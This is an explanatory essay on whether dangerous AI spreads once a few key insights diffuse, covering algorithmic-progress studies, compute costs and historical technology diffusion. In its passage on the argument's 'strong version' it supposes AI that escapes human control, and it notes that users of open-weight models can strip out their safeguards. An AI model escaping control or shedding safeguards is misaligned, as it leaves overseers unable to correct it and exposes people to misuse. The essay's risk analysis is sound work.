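# The spread of technological breakthroughs and the argument that AI becomes dangerous once a few insights are widely known

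## The argument and the terms it uses

A technological breakthrough seldom stays with the people who made it. Others buy the product, copy the method, hire someone who knows it or work it out for themselves, so a capability that began in one laboratory may spread to thousands of companies, governments and individuals. Scholars of innovation call this diffusion. It is usually welcome, since a vaccine does little good while only its inventor can make it. But when a technology can also do serious harm, diffusion lets more people cause that harm.

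One argument about artificial intelligence (AI) builds on that last point. It holds that most people can't build dangerous AI systems largely because doing so takes a handful of ideas that nobody has had yet or only a few people know. Once those ideas spread, as the argument expects, the remaining obstacles are computers, data, money and skill, which tend to become cheaper or more common. The pool of people who could build a dangerous system then grows from a few rich companies to many groups and perhaps to individuals, until it includes somebody reckless or hostile enough to cause a disaster that the rest cannot prevent.

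Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Dangerous AI depends on a few insights, meaning ideas that one person can state and another can take over.
2. Insights spread, or other people find them independently.
3. The other inputs (skill, data, money and compute, which is the computing work that goes into an AI model) become cheap enough for many.
4. Among many holders of the capability, someone will cause a catastrophe, by intent or by accident.
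5. Defences do not keep pace.

The argument needs all five premises, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each premise has an 80 per cent probability given the earlier ones, the probability that all five are true is about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). This figure is only a rough guide, because someone who steals or downloads a finished model does not need the ideas that went into it, and so bypasses premises 1 and 2. A false premise would not make AI safe, because a single careless company could cause the same disaster without any diffusion.

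Much of current policy assumes that premise 3 is false. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, argues that existing AI rules assume a "Big Compute" paradigm, in which capable systems need large infrastructure. He thinks that smaller, decentralised, open models, which are easy to modify and can be trained with less risk of detection, will probably become common. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, argue that falling costs let more groups reproduce what AI can already do, but also help the biggest spenders push further ahead. Followers will reach the point of danger if it is a fixed level of capability, but they may never reach it if it depends on having better AI than the defenders have, however cheap training becomes.

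### Terms

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology from those who first had it to others who use it or make it. When a laboratory trains its models by a method it read about in a rival's paper, the method has diffused. An *insight* is an idea that someone can state and pass on, such as a method or a design principle. One example is the idea that a program can learn a language by predicting the next word of a text. The trained program and the machines that trained it are not insights.

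The *frontier* consists of the developers with the most capable models at a given time, and a *follower* is anyone who reaches the same capability later. The *lag* is the time in between. OpenAI was at the frontier in May 2020 with GPT-3, a language model. In May 2022, Meta's researchers published a model they called comparable, so Meta was a follower with a lag of two years. A lag is meaningful only for a stated group, because a capability may reach a rich company in months and a hobbyist years afterwards.

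A *holder* is any person, group or state that has a capability and can use it without anyone else's permission. Somebody who runs a model on a computer at home is a holder, but somebody with a chatbot subscription is not, since the provider can refuse a request or close the account.

*Compute* means the operations a computer performs to train or run a model, and by extension the chips that perform them. GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations to train. Training adjusts a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Copying them costs next to nothing, so a thief avoids the largest expense, which is training. Thompson, in slides on the World Bank's website, calls cybersecurity crucial in a future where only very large models have advanced abilities.

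An *open-weight model*, such as the Chinese model Kimi K3, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Its developer cannot take back copies that other people have already saved. *Distillation* transfers part of a model's ability to another model without access to the first one's weights. A company puts a few hundred thousand questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them.

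A *dual-use* technology has ordinary beneficial uses and can also do serious harm. In an example from Thompson's slides, both the developing world and cybercriminals would get better tools if small, cheap models turned out to have advanced abilities.

People often confuse three kinds of spread. The spread of use means that more people use a product, such as a chatbot that a company runs for them. The spread of the ability to make means that more people could build such a system themselves. The spread of misuse means that more people do harm with it, and it need not follow either of the others. A swindler who drafts letters with a subscription chatbot misuses AI but could not build it, while a university group may know how to train a model and never harm anyone. Open-weight models fall between using and making, since their users can retrain them and strip out safeguards even if they could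 not build anything like them from scratch. Figures on how fast a chatbot gained users are therefore no evidence of how many people could build one, though writers on AI's rapid spread sometimes treat them that way.

### A strong version and a weak one

The harm from the last step depends on what the AI itself can do, and people who make the argument imagine different capabilities.

In the strong version, the AI escapes human control, and one builder is enough to cause a global catastrophe, even without meaning to. In a 2006 draft of his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on catastrophic risk from AI, emphasized such mistakes. He wrote that few people would knowingly press a button that causes a global catastrophe, but they may feel sure that it does something else. Researchers might combine many working algorithms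 without deeply understanding the resulting system, and believe on thin grounds that it will be friendly. Or they might think it too weak to hurt anybody and not much care what it does. Ignorance alone is not deadly in his account, because builders who know that they don't know how to make a friendly AI can hold back. This matters a good deal for premise 4, because screening out terrorists does nothing about confident, well-meaning engineers, who are far more numerous.

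In the weak version, the AI remains a tool that does roughly what its user wants, and its spread makes misuse more frequent and larger in scale. The most obvious example is computer security. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) reports an assessment by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests AI models, which found that open-weight models are catching up with the most advanced models in cyber abilities. Defenders therefore have a short time to prepare before today's best abilities may be available without the safeguards that companies put on their own models. Clark has a stake in the matter because he co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the assessment is AISI's.

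Evidence for the weak version is not evidence for the strong one. People can count frauds and break-ins to see whether they rise as a capability spreads, but they cannot do this for a catastrophe that happens once. A defence that stops nine attacks in ten also helps a great deal against fraud but very little against a system that needs to escape only once. Before nuclear and biological weapons, most people cooperated with the society they lived in, and the rest could do damage, but not on a global scale. If AI does not change this, the weak version may be right even if the strong one is wrong.

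### Where the argument comes from

The best-known statement of the argument is a joke, Yudkowsky's "law of mad science". As quoted in Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore’s Law for Mad Science Inevitable?*, "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world" drops by one point every 18 months. The joke is modeled on Moore's law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling. Futurist Speaker places the remark nearly twenty years after 1996, which is too late, because it already appears in the published version of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2008), and was not new then.

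The numbers shouldn't be taken literally, but they show how a slow, steady fall in the threshold produces a fast rise in the number of people able to destroy the world. IQ scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so on paper about 250,000 of the world's eight billion people would score above 160, and nearly 11 million above 145. If the threshold falls one point every 18 months, it takes 22 and a half years to drop from 160 to 145, and the number of people above it grows more than fortyfold. The same is true of any barrier that only a very small share of the population can clear at first.

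Intelligence may not be the right barrier to consider. In a discussion of the law on Schneier on Security (2015), the blog of the security expert Bruce Schneier, one reader objected that resourcefulness counts for more. This reader could probably find enough on the internet to build a nuclear bomb without a strong grasp of the physics, but would have no way to get the materials. This is only a blog comment, but it is the natural objection to premise 3. Whether it applies to AI depends on whether compute stays as hard to get as plutonium. In his thought experiment of "easy nukes", Nick Bostrom asks only what would have happened if the bomb had been simple to make. Under the law, destruction really is getting easier, and at a steady rate. Yudkowsky's one-liner includes no evidence for the rate or for its being steady.

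Asya Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, gave the strong version a more definite shape. Her subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can act on its own across the whole range of intellectual work. In a note of a few paragraphs for AI Impacts, a research project on the long-run effects of AI, she describes a world in which very many people can build dangerous AGI before anyone can build the safe kind. She names four conditions that would make this likely:

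- Safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI.
- Software, and not compute, is what limits progress.
- Individuals' compute grows quickly, and existing techniques lead more directly to unsafe AGI than to safe AGI.
- Organisations cannot keep software secret for long, because their security is poor or because others will go as far as extortion to get it.

She does not say that all four must hold, and two of them look more like alternative routes, since compute has to become cheap only if compute, rather than software, is the limit. Her scenario depends on the order of events, because safe AGI might protect everyone else if it came first. She also describes a similar case, which is premise 5 in its most demanding form, where safe AGI does come first but is too weak in defence to stop the unsafe systems that soon follow.

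Bergal based her view on the state of machine learning in 2020. Large organisations made most of the progress, smaller teams soon reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources, and strong norms of openness spread knowledge through the field. She thought a company that turned secretive could find it harder to recruit. She calls her view an intuition and asks readers whether they should take such scenarios seriously at all. One reply called them unlikely. An obvious reason for doubt is that a few people will be able to build AGI before many can, and those few may have changed the world by then.

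Oliver Sourbut addresses that doubt in *Is the Cat Out of the Bag?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026 and adapted from a memo he wrote for AISI a year earlier. He grants that the first powerful AI, or whoever owns it, could conceivably shut out every rival project, but he asks how long that would take and what would happen in the meantime. His main thesis is that AI techniques are typically simple once discovered, that compute gets exponentially cheaper unless something intervenes, and that many others may therefore follow the frontier quickly. He suspects that the know-how for AGI is already widespread. In his view, competent researchers have no finished recipe but can see a narrowing set of plausible designs, and they lack mainly the money to try them.

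As a limiting case, he imagines the crudest possible method, imitating evolution in a large simulated environment. The code would be simple but the compute is out of reach, so it would take decades of cheaper chips before almost anyone could stumble into AGI this way. He does not expect it to take that long, because better ideas exist. Among the things that speed followers up, he ranks theft, leaks and deliberate releases of trained models first and distillation second, both ahead of cheaper compute. Published papers, industry gossip and people changing jobs rank lower. If this order is right, followers gain the most speed from methods that don't require them to learn the insights, and premises 1 and 2 matter less than the argument's usual wording suggests.

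The evidence for widespread know-how is weaker. Part of it is Sourbut's own recollection that by 2021 he had a good sense of a plausible path to general AI, and such recollections are self-flattering. He also concedes that experimenters still had to find the working details. Most of the difficulty may lie in those details, in which case knowledge of AGI's outline could be widespread while very few people could build it. He doesn't call any of these tendencies a law of nature, and he says that regulation or hoarding by a few buyers, for example, might reverse the fall in compute prices.

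## Does dangerous AI depend on a few insights?

Sourbut partly concedes that most of the difficulty of building AI lies in the working details. If so, premise 1 is doubtful, because thousands of details don't spread the way one idea does. People have argued for years about how many ideas building AI takes, though some of that disagreement is only about how to count them.

### What counts as one insight

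Nearly all large language models use the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. For each word in a passage, the network computes how much weight to give the other words, a method called attention. Earlier researchers had added attention to networks that processed text one word at a time. The Google researchers removed the word-by-word processing, relied on attention instead, and borrowed several known techniques for keeping training stable. People who think progress comes from a few insights will count the Transformer as one of them, but it can also be counted as half a dozen.

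A workable rule is to count a change as one insight if someone can describe it in a few pages and others get a large gain from applying it, such as matching the old performance with a tenth of the compute. The tenfold threshold is arbitrary, but it excludes the many small adjustments in research papers. Under this rule, the Transformer counts as one insight, because the parts it borrowed had existed for years without producing such a gain. A carefully cleaned collection of training text doesn't count, however useful it is, because nobody can write it down in a few pages.

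The strong version of the argument is about ideas that nobody has had yet. Past insights are evidence about those ideas only by analogy, so the numbers below are a less precise guide to future insights than they may appear.

### Few deep ideas or thousands of small ones

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. Yudkowsky expected a few deep ideas about the architecture of a mind to matter most, and gave the human brain as one example. Human and chimpanzee brains have much in common, yet only humans took over the planet, so a modest change in design can evidently make an enormous difference.

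Hanson's counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 he showed the public its first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Few people have had so many of the key ideas so early. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He wrote that most tools also need "thousands of small insights" that accumulate among a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky attributed the difference between Engelbart and the brain mainly to feedback, meaning how quickly a system's output makes the system itself better. That may be right about an AI that improves itself, but it doesn't settle how many ideas somebody needs to build the first one.

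Hanson thinks the same holds for innovation in general. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he points to research on innovation, which finds mostly small improvements and an occasional larger one, and to citation counts, which show no field advancing in a few great leaps. The citation evidence is weak because citations measure attention from other researchers, and a paper can get plenty of attention for a change that saves hardly any compute.

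Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about Cyc, a project to build an intelligent program by entering a vast number of facts by hand. Hanson liked it because he thought a capable mind consists largely of accumulated content. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective that scores the debate's predictions, lists Cyc among those that are relatively easy to judge. This one clearly went Yudkowsky's way, since today's models learn from raw text. But they learn from trillions of words, so Hanson may still have been right that a machine needs a great deal of content, even though he backed the wrong way of supplying it.

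Rich Sutton, an AI pioneer, considered the same history in his essay "The Bitter Lesson", which *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises. He observed that researchers kept trying to design knowledge into their systems, but breakthroughs more often came from simple algorithms that could use more compute. This fits neither man's view perfectly. It supports Yudkowsky on the number of ideas needed, but it also suggests that ideas alone won't get far without compute.

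### The case for a simple method nobody has found

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defends the boldest current version of the argument that dangerous AI depends on a few insights. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (2026), he expects a different kind of AI to eventually replace large language models (LLMs). He expects that its abilities will not depend on training data and that it will need very little compute to train.

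Byrnes argues from neuroscience that a powerful and fairly simple learning method exists, and that nobody yet knows how it works. The human cortex has about 100 million repeating units of similar structure, and he thinks the whole cortex is one learning method that starts out more or less blank. The instructions for building a brain must fit in the genome, which is small. People later used that same brain to invent farming, computers and rockets, which evolution had not prepared them for. Byrnes guesses that one consumer graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022.

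Millions of people already own such a card. If Byrnes is right, the diffusion argument becomes much stronger, because premises 1 and 3 would come true at the same time.

There are several reasons to doubt him. The genome holds roughly 750 megabytes, which limits the length of the instructions for a brain but leaves room for many ideas. The brain also has about 100 trillion synapses. If a program needed one byte for each, it would fill about three thousand cards with 32 gigabytes of memory apiece, though nobody knows whether one byte per synapse is the right estimate. Neuroscientists have also worked on the cortex for decades without finding its method. Byrnes replies that simple ideas can take a long time to occur to anyone, and gives wheels on suitcases as an example. That is fair, but an idea that has gone undiscovered for decades may go undiscovered for several more.

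Another objection is that researchers have designed several alternatives to the Transformer that match it but don't go far beyond it, which suggests that the choice of method matters less than the amount of compute. Byrnes's supporters can answer that these designs all belong to the same general approach and share its limits. Neither side can prove its point until somebody finds a better method or researchers stop looking for one.

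Sourbut's argument doesn't depend on such a discovery. To illustrate the narrowing set of designs, he lists methods that might let AI stay coherent over a long task, an ability he thought it still lacked. A model could summarise what it has read, keep a memory it can write to and consult, train on longer tasks, or delegate parts of a plan. He expects some selection of these to work. But the list doesn't show how much each method would help, and most plausible improvements to language models have helped very little when measured.

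### Taking past progress apart

Much of the argument used to rest on anecdotes. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred or so little things, which fits Hanson's view. Others answered that the main difference was much more compute applied to the same simple design.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) compares published language models and estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which innovations were responsible.

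Researchers took a small modern Transformer and undid its improvements one at a time. In one run, they brought back an older way of encoding each word's position in a sentence. In another, they replaced the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. Each time, they measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same accuracy.

Hardly any single change gave even a twofold gain. The researchers then compared the complete modern Transformer with an LSTM, the standard type of network before 2017, which reads text word by word, and found a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains together would have predicted 21.7, so the improvements overlap, and someone who adopts all the published ones gains less than the separate results suggest. Even after including rough estimates from other studies for improvements they had not tested, such as better training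 text, the researchers reached a factor of only about 76, nearly 300 times too small to explain 22,000.

They explain the gap by saying that some innovations help more as compute grows. To test this, they trained Transformers and LSTMs in many sizes, up to 29 million weights, and measured how the error in predicting the next word fell. Some error is unavoidable, because nobody can predict a text perfectly. Each tenfold increase in compute removed about 19 per cent of the avoidable error for the Transformer and 14 per cent for the LSTM. In symbols, the avoidable error was proportional to C^(−0.093) for the Transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is the compute.

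This small difference compounds as compute grows. When a Transformer gets ten times more compute, an LSTM needs about 24 times more to match the improvement, because 10^(0.093/0.067) is about 24. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in its compute. The advantage was a factor of 7.9 near the low end of the compute range tested and 29 at a higher level, and the researchers estimated it at about 77 for the training budgets of 2017. By contrast, removing the improvements made to the Transformer since 2017 raised the compute needed by about the same factor at every scale.

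They found one other innovation of this kind, and it is almost purely an insight. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can use it to train a bigger model or to train on more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised using most of any increase in compute for a bigger model. In 2022, DeepMind researchers, whose own model was called Chinchilla, found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. This correction fits into one sentence, requires nothing extra to apply, and saves more compute the more a developer has.

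For a typical 2023 compute budget of about 10²² operations, Gundlach and colleagues credit the Transformer with a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction with 3.7-fold and everything else with 2.6-fold, for a total of roughly 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, the researchers use logarithms to calculate each one's share. The Transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the progress they could explain, and the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction together account for 88 per cent.

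The total of 3,360 is uncertain, but the finding that one or two ideas account for most of it survived the researchers' checks. Their largest experiments used about 10¹⁷ operations, and they extrapolated the results across five further powers of ten. When they changed the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, and a cruder version of the same check gave a range from 17 to over two million. They also found very little literature on how to train large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Ho and colleagues had looked for innovations that change the exponents and found the effect negligible, but they used published models, where bigger budgets and newer methods tend to arrive together and are hard to separate. An experiment can vary one while holding the other fixed.

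The Transformer counts as an insight under the tenfold rule at the compute scale of 2017, but it falls just short of the threshold at the smallest scale that Gundlach and colleagues tested. So the number of insights depends on how much compute people have.

### A small builder who knows the insight

Under Premise 1, someone who learns the crucial idea can then build the dangerous system. Scale-dependence makes this less plausible. Suppose that a dangerous system takes 10²⁵ operations to train. A group that has read every relevant paper but can run only 10²⁰ operations could use its knowledge only to train a good small model. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for someone training with 10¹⁶ operations, better methods may have brought only a 20-fold gain in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would have brought through better chips.

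That example exaggerates the handicap, because 10¹⁶ operations is a tiny amount. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote nanochat, a program that trains a model to match GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge questions. The training takes three hours on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips and costs $73. Even if the chips ran at a third of their top speed, that would be about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, well above the typical compute budget of 2017. So a hobbyist with $73 already gets most of the benefit that the Transformer's inventors got, but misses the further gain at compute budgets many thousands of times larger.

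This also affects forecasts. The compute needed for a given capability seems to fall steeply every year, and people who worry about diffusion often project that fall into the future. Suppose a company trains larger Transformers every year without changing the design. Its efficiency improves by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, which fall further behind as models grow, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Only the second comparison matters to a small builder, who wouldn't use an LSTM anyway. If much of the past decline is of the first kind, the compute needed for dangerous capabilities will fall more slowly than the headline rates suggest, unless somebody has a new idea.

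*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), by the research group Forethought, suggests that the effect may be even larger. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each word, as worth a factor of two at any scale. Forethought points to two later studies that put the factor at 7 and 20, growing with compute in both cases. It also suspects that reinforcement learning, which trains models to reason by rewarding correct answers, works poorly on models below a certain size, because a model must sometimes answer correctly to be rewarded. Forethought acknowledges that the evidence for this is only suggestive.

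### Gains that come from data

AI progress depends on training data as well as on insights and compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took an openly published training method and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on the combinations and tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Switching from 2019 methods to 2025 methods reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, while switching from 2019 text to 2025 text reduced it by a factor of 12. The two gains were largely independent, so better text helped whatever the method.

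This partly supports Hanson, since many people gathered and filtered the text over the years. But it is less reassuring than it seems for anyone worried about diffusion, because the collections used in the experiment are public, and a follower can download them instead of repeating that work.

The result may not hold for the largest models. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations, and they think large models may cope well with mediocre text, so that careful selection matters less. They also warn against dismissing the small improvements in method. Many of these save little compute, so they barely affect measured efficiency, but nobody could train a frontier model without them. They stop a long training run from breaking down, or let it run on many thousands of chips at once. I think this is the best argument for Hanson's thousands of small insights.

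Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* now accepts that most progress in software may come from better data, and that much of the measured gain may come from scaling up a handful of innovations. The concession carries some weight because Epoch AI is the research organisation that produced the 22,000-fold estimate.

### What it took to find past insights

A small group might also make the discoveries itself. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, and adds up the compute used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper. The Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single eight-chip machine, about 1/7,500 of the compute used to train GPT-3 three years later. Researchers with no more than eight H100 chips could have made about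 half of the innovations.

Barnett's list understates the compute that discovery took. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, and other people often did the compute-intensive work of checking that an idea still held for larger models. Barnett also had no access to closed laboratories' unpublished findings. The compute used to develop new innovations has grown by a factor of about two and a half a year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations, more than GPT-3 took. The list also doesn't show how important each innovation was. Most of the 36 may be minor, in which case the small amount of compute they took reveals little about how much an innovation as important as the Transformer would need.

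An idea that helps only in large models can also be hard to discover because it may look mediocre in a small test. For example, Byrnes suggests that the Chinchilla correction took until 2022 because the mistake it fixed hardly mattered before training runs became huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs. As training budgets grow, such ideas eventually become easier for latecomers to find. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer, even a clumsy version of it would beat an LSTM about a hundredfold at 2026 budgets, so someone would soon notice.

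### Which mix of insight and compute makes the premise true

Premise 1 is fully true only if the missing insights are few and also work with little compute. A leaked paper or a clever blog post could then be enough to make dangerous AI possible. Nobody has demonstrated such a method, so the argument that one exists relies on the example of the brain. Byrnes also finds some support in the history of language models. By his count, changes to the core learning method since 2018 add up to less than a tenfold improvement over the Transformer, which suggests that once people have the right idea, they quickly get close to its limits. If so, a new method would not need years of refinement before it became dangerous. He calls this weak evidence, and he has never trained a language model himself.

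If the insights are few but need a great deal of compute, the premise is true but supports the argument much less. The Transformer has been public since 2017, but only a few companies can pay for the largest training runs. The number of possible builders then depends on the price of compute, which is premise 3. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 mostly suggest that the insights are few and need a great deal of compute. The arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, perhaps suggests the same. One estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite equates that step with a tenfold gain in training compute, which is enough to count as another insight, but running such models costs considerably more.

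If capability comes from thousands of small improvements and a large amount of good data, premise 1 is false as it stands, and nobody could pass on the essentials in a few pages. But much of that work is stored in code, text collections and trained weights, which people can copy, so dangerous systems might spread anyway.

Byrnes's scenario would quickly start to look likely if somebody published a learning method that, with 10¹⁹ operations, matched Transformers trained with a thousand times as many. Testing such a method would cost less than a hundred dollars in computer time, and thousands of people could repeat the test within days.

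## How fast innovations have spread in the past

Earlier innovations usually took years or decades to spread, whereas a cheap new learning method might spread within days. Claims that AI spreads faster than older technologies often compare different measures. Most historical figures count the users of a technology, and far fewer measure how soon other people learn to make it.

### The S-shaped curve

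The share of people who use a successful innovation usually follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly at first, then steeply, and levels off when few people are left to adopt. The sociologist Everett Rogers made this pattern famous in his 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*. According to *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026), he divided people by when they adopt into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. How readily the later groups follow the earlier ones depends on social norms and channels of communication as well as on the innovation itself. One of his examples is the Dvorak keyboard of 1932, which hardly anyone adopted, although he considered it better than the usual layout.

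At least two processes produce an S-shaped adoption curve. One is contagion, in which people adopt something after seeing others use it, so each new user helps recruit the next. The other requires no contact between people. For example, the price of a machine may fall steadily while most potential buyers have middling budgets and a few are rich or poor. The rich buy first, then the large middle group within a short time, then the poor, which also produces an S-shaped curve.

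If people lack the know-how to build a dangerous AI system, the number of builders grows as people learn from one another, and secrecy can slow that growth. Secrecy doesn't help if they lack only the money, because the number then grows as prices fall. It isn't possible to tell which is happening from the shape of the adoption curve alone.

### The Bass model

The marketing scholar Frank Bass put the contagion account into an equation. Let F(t) be the share of all eventual users who have adopted by time t. Those who have not adopted yet do so at the rate p + qF(t). The number p stands for independent adoption, by people who need no example, and q stands for imitation, which grows with the share already using the product. Since only the remaining 1 − F(t) can still adopt, the share grows at the rate

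dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF).

*A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 applications of such models, and the averages usually quoted from it are p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year. With these values, people adopt at a rate of 3 per cent a year at the start. Once half of them have the product, the other half adopt at a rate of 22 per cent a year (0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5). New adoptions keep rising until the influence of more users no longer makes up for the shrinking number of people left to adopt. The peak comes after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years, here about 6.2, when 46 per cent have adopted. The share of people who have adopted goes from 10 to 90 per cent in nine and a half years.

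The timing of the peak is very sensitive to p. With p at 0.003 and the same q, sales peak after 12.6 years. *The Bass Model*, a teaching note by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, works through a room temperature control unit with p = 0.1 and q = 0.41, which puts the peak at 2.8 years. If p is larger than q, sales are highest at launch and then fall, as with blockbuster films.

Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, applied the equation to past sales of eleven products and predicted the sales peak and its timing well. Predicting future sales is harder because, according to the course notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, stable estimates require data up to the sales peak, by which time the model is no longer needed. Lilien and colleagues warn that the record is also biased towards success, because researchers know little about the sales of failed products.

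A more basic problem with the diffusion argument is that its model takes the number of eventual users as given and assumes that they all adopt in the end. People disagree about whether ten groups or ten million will ever be able to build a dangerous AI system, and fitting a curve to the first few builders cannot settle that.

### Hybrid corn

The classic study of an S-curve is about American farmers' adoption of hybrid corn, which grows from seed that breeders produce by crossing inbred lines and yields more than ordinary corn. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed in each state and in smaller crop reporting districts. Each curve is described by its origin (when planting took off), its slope (how fast it rose) and its ceiling (where it levelled off). AcaWiki's *Hybrid corn*, a summary of the study, reports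 that the curves accounted for 98 per cent or more of the variation. This close fit is less impressive than it sounds, because a logistic curve will fit almost any share that rises smoothly from zero to nearly 100 per cent.

By 1918 the geneticist Donald Jones had worked out the method that made hybrid corn seed practical, but farmers did not plant it widely until the early 1930s, and Alabama started well after Iowa. Corn bred for Iowa does poorly in Alabama, so breeders had to develop new hybrids for each region, and seed companies had to decide that the region was worth entering. Griliches attributes the regions' different starting dates to these two delays. Regions also differed in how fast farmers switched and in the share of corn land eventually planted with hybrids, and he attributes much of this to how much farmers stood to gain.

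For well over a decade, the insight behind hybrid corn was public but hardly anyone used it, because someone still had to breed varieties for local conditions and build the seed business. The farmers who eventually planted the seed didn't learn to make it. They bought more from the seed company every year, because seed saved from a hybrid crop gives a poorer harvest. By the 1950s most American corn came from hybrid seed, but few people could produce that seed. Chatbot subscribers, like those farmers, generally rely on a company for a product they can't make themselves.

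Sociologists objected to Griliches's emphasis on profit and gave more weight to neighbours, informal networks and local organisations. Skinner and Staiger's *Technology Adoption* returned to the dispute by comparing how American states adopted hybrid corn, tractors, computers and treatments for heart attacks. Some states were repeatedly early, and schooling and social ties predicted this better than income did. This supports the sociologists, though Griliches's account still explains why Alabama could not have adopted hybrid corn as early as Iowa did.

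### From country to country

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Records of when each country first used a technology are often missing, so Comin and Hobijn estimated the dates with a model of how use grows after a technology arrives. On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention, but the delay varied widely across countries and technologies.

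The 47-year average is a poor yardstick for AI because it mixes old and new technologies. Comin and Hobijn also found that countries have adopted newer technologies faster than old ones. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito measured how quickly countries that use little of a technology catch up with those that use a lot. The gap closes by about 4 per cent a year for a typical technology, which means it halves in roughly 17 years. For technologies developed since 1925, it closes three times as fast as for earlier ones. A chatbot that reaches most countries within a year or two therefore continues a trend that began long before AI, and it would be fairer to compare it with the mobile phone or the internet.

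The S-curve describes how many people use a technology at all. When Comin and colleagues instead measured how much each country used a technology, the logistic shape disappeared. In *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2014) studied 25 technologies and found that poor countries now get new technologies sooner after rich ones than they used to, but the gap in how widely they end up using them has grown.

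All these studies are about use. A country that imports every one of its telephones still counts as having adopted the telephone.

### How soon rivals can make the same thing

The economist Edwin Mansfield asked companies how long it took competitors to find out what a company was doing and produce their own version. This is closer to the diffusion argument, because premises 2 and 3 depend on the spread of the ability to make a technology.

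Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms to measure how quickly information leaked to rivals. Rivals generally knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information on how a new product or process worked within about a year. These figures are averages of what companies reported, and a company may not know exactly when its rivals found out. Still, they suggest that companies can keep such information secret for months or a year or two.

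*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures a similar process by counting citations. The most common delay before one firm cites another's scientific papers is 3.3 years, compared with 4.8 years for technology in the same companies. Published knowledge spreads faster, which is relevant to machine learning because the field has been so open. These delays are longer than Mansfield's, partly because a citation appears only after the second firm has done and published its own work.

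A firm that knows how a product works must still do more work before it can sell its own version. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a second study, for which he and his co-workers gathered data on 48 new products from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Competitors had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating firms supplied detailed estimates for the other 14. The costs of imitation included research, a prototype or pilot plant, factory equipment, the start of manufacturing and marketing, and getting around any patent. Mansfield and his co-workers measured imitation time from when the imitator began its own research to when its product went on sale.

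On average, imitation cost about 65 per cent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 per cent as long. If a company needed five years to bring a product to market, an average imitator would need three and a half. An imitator that waited until it could buy the product and take it apart would arrive three and a half years late, but one that started work from early reports while the original was still in development might be only a year or two behind.

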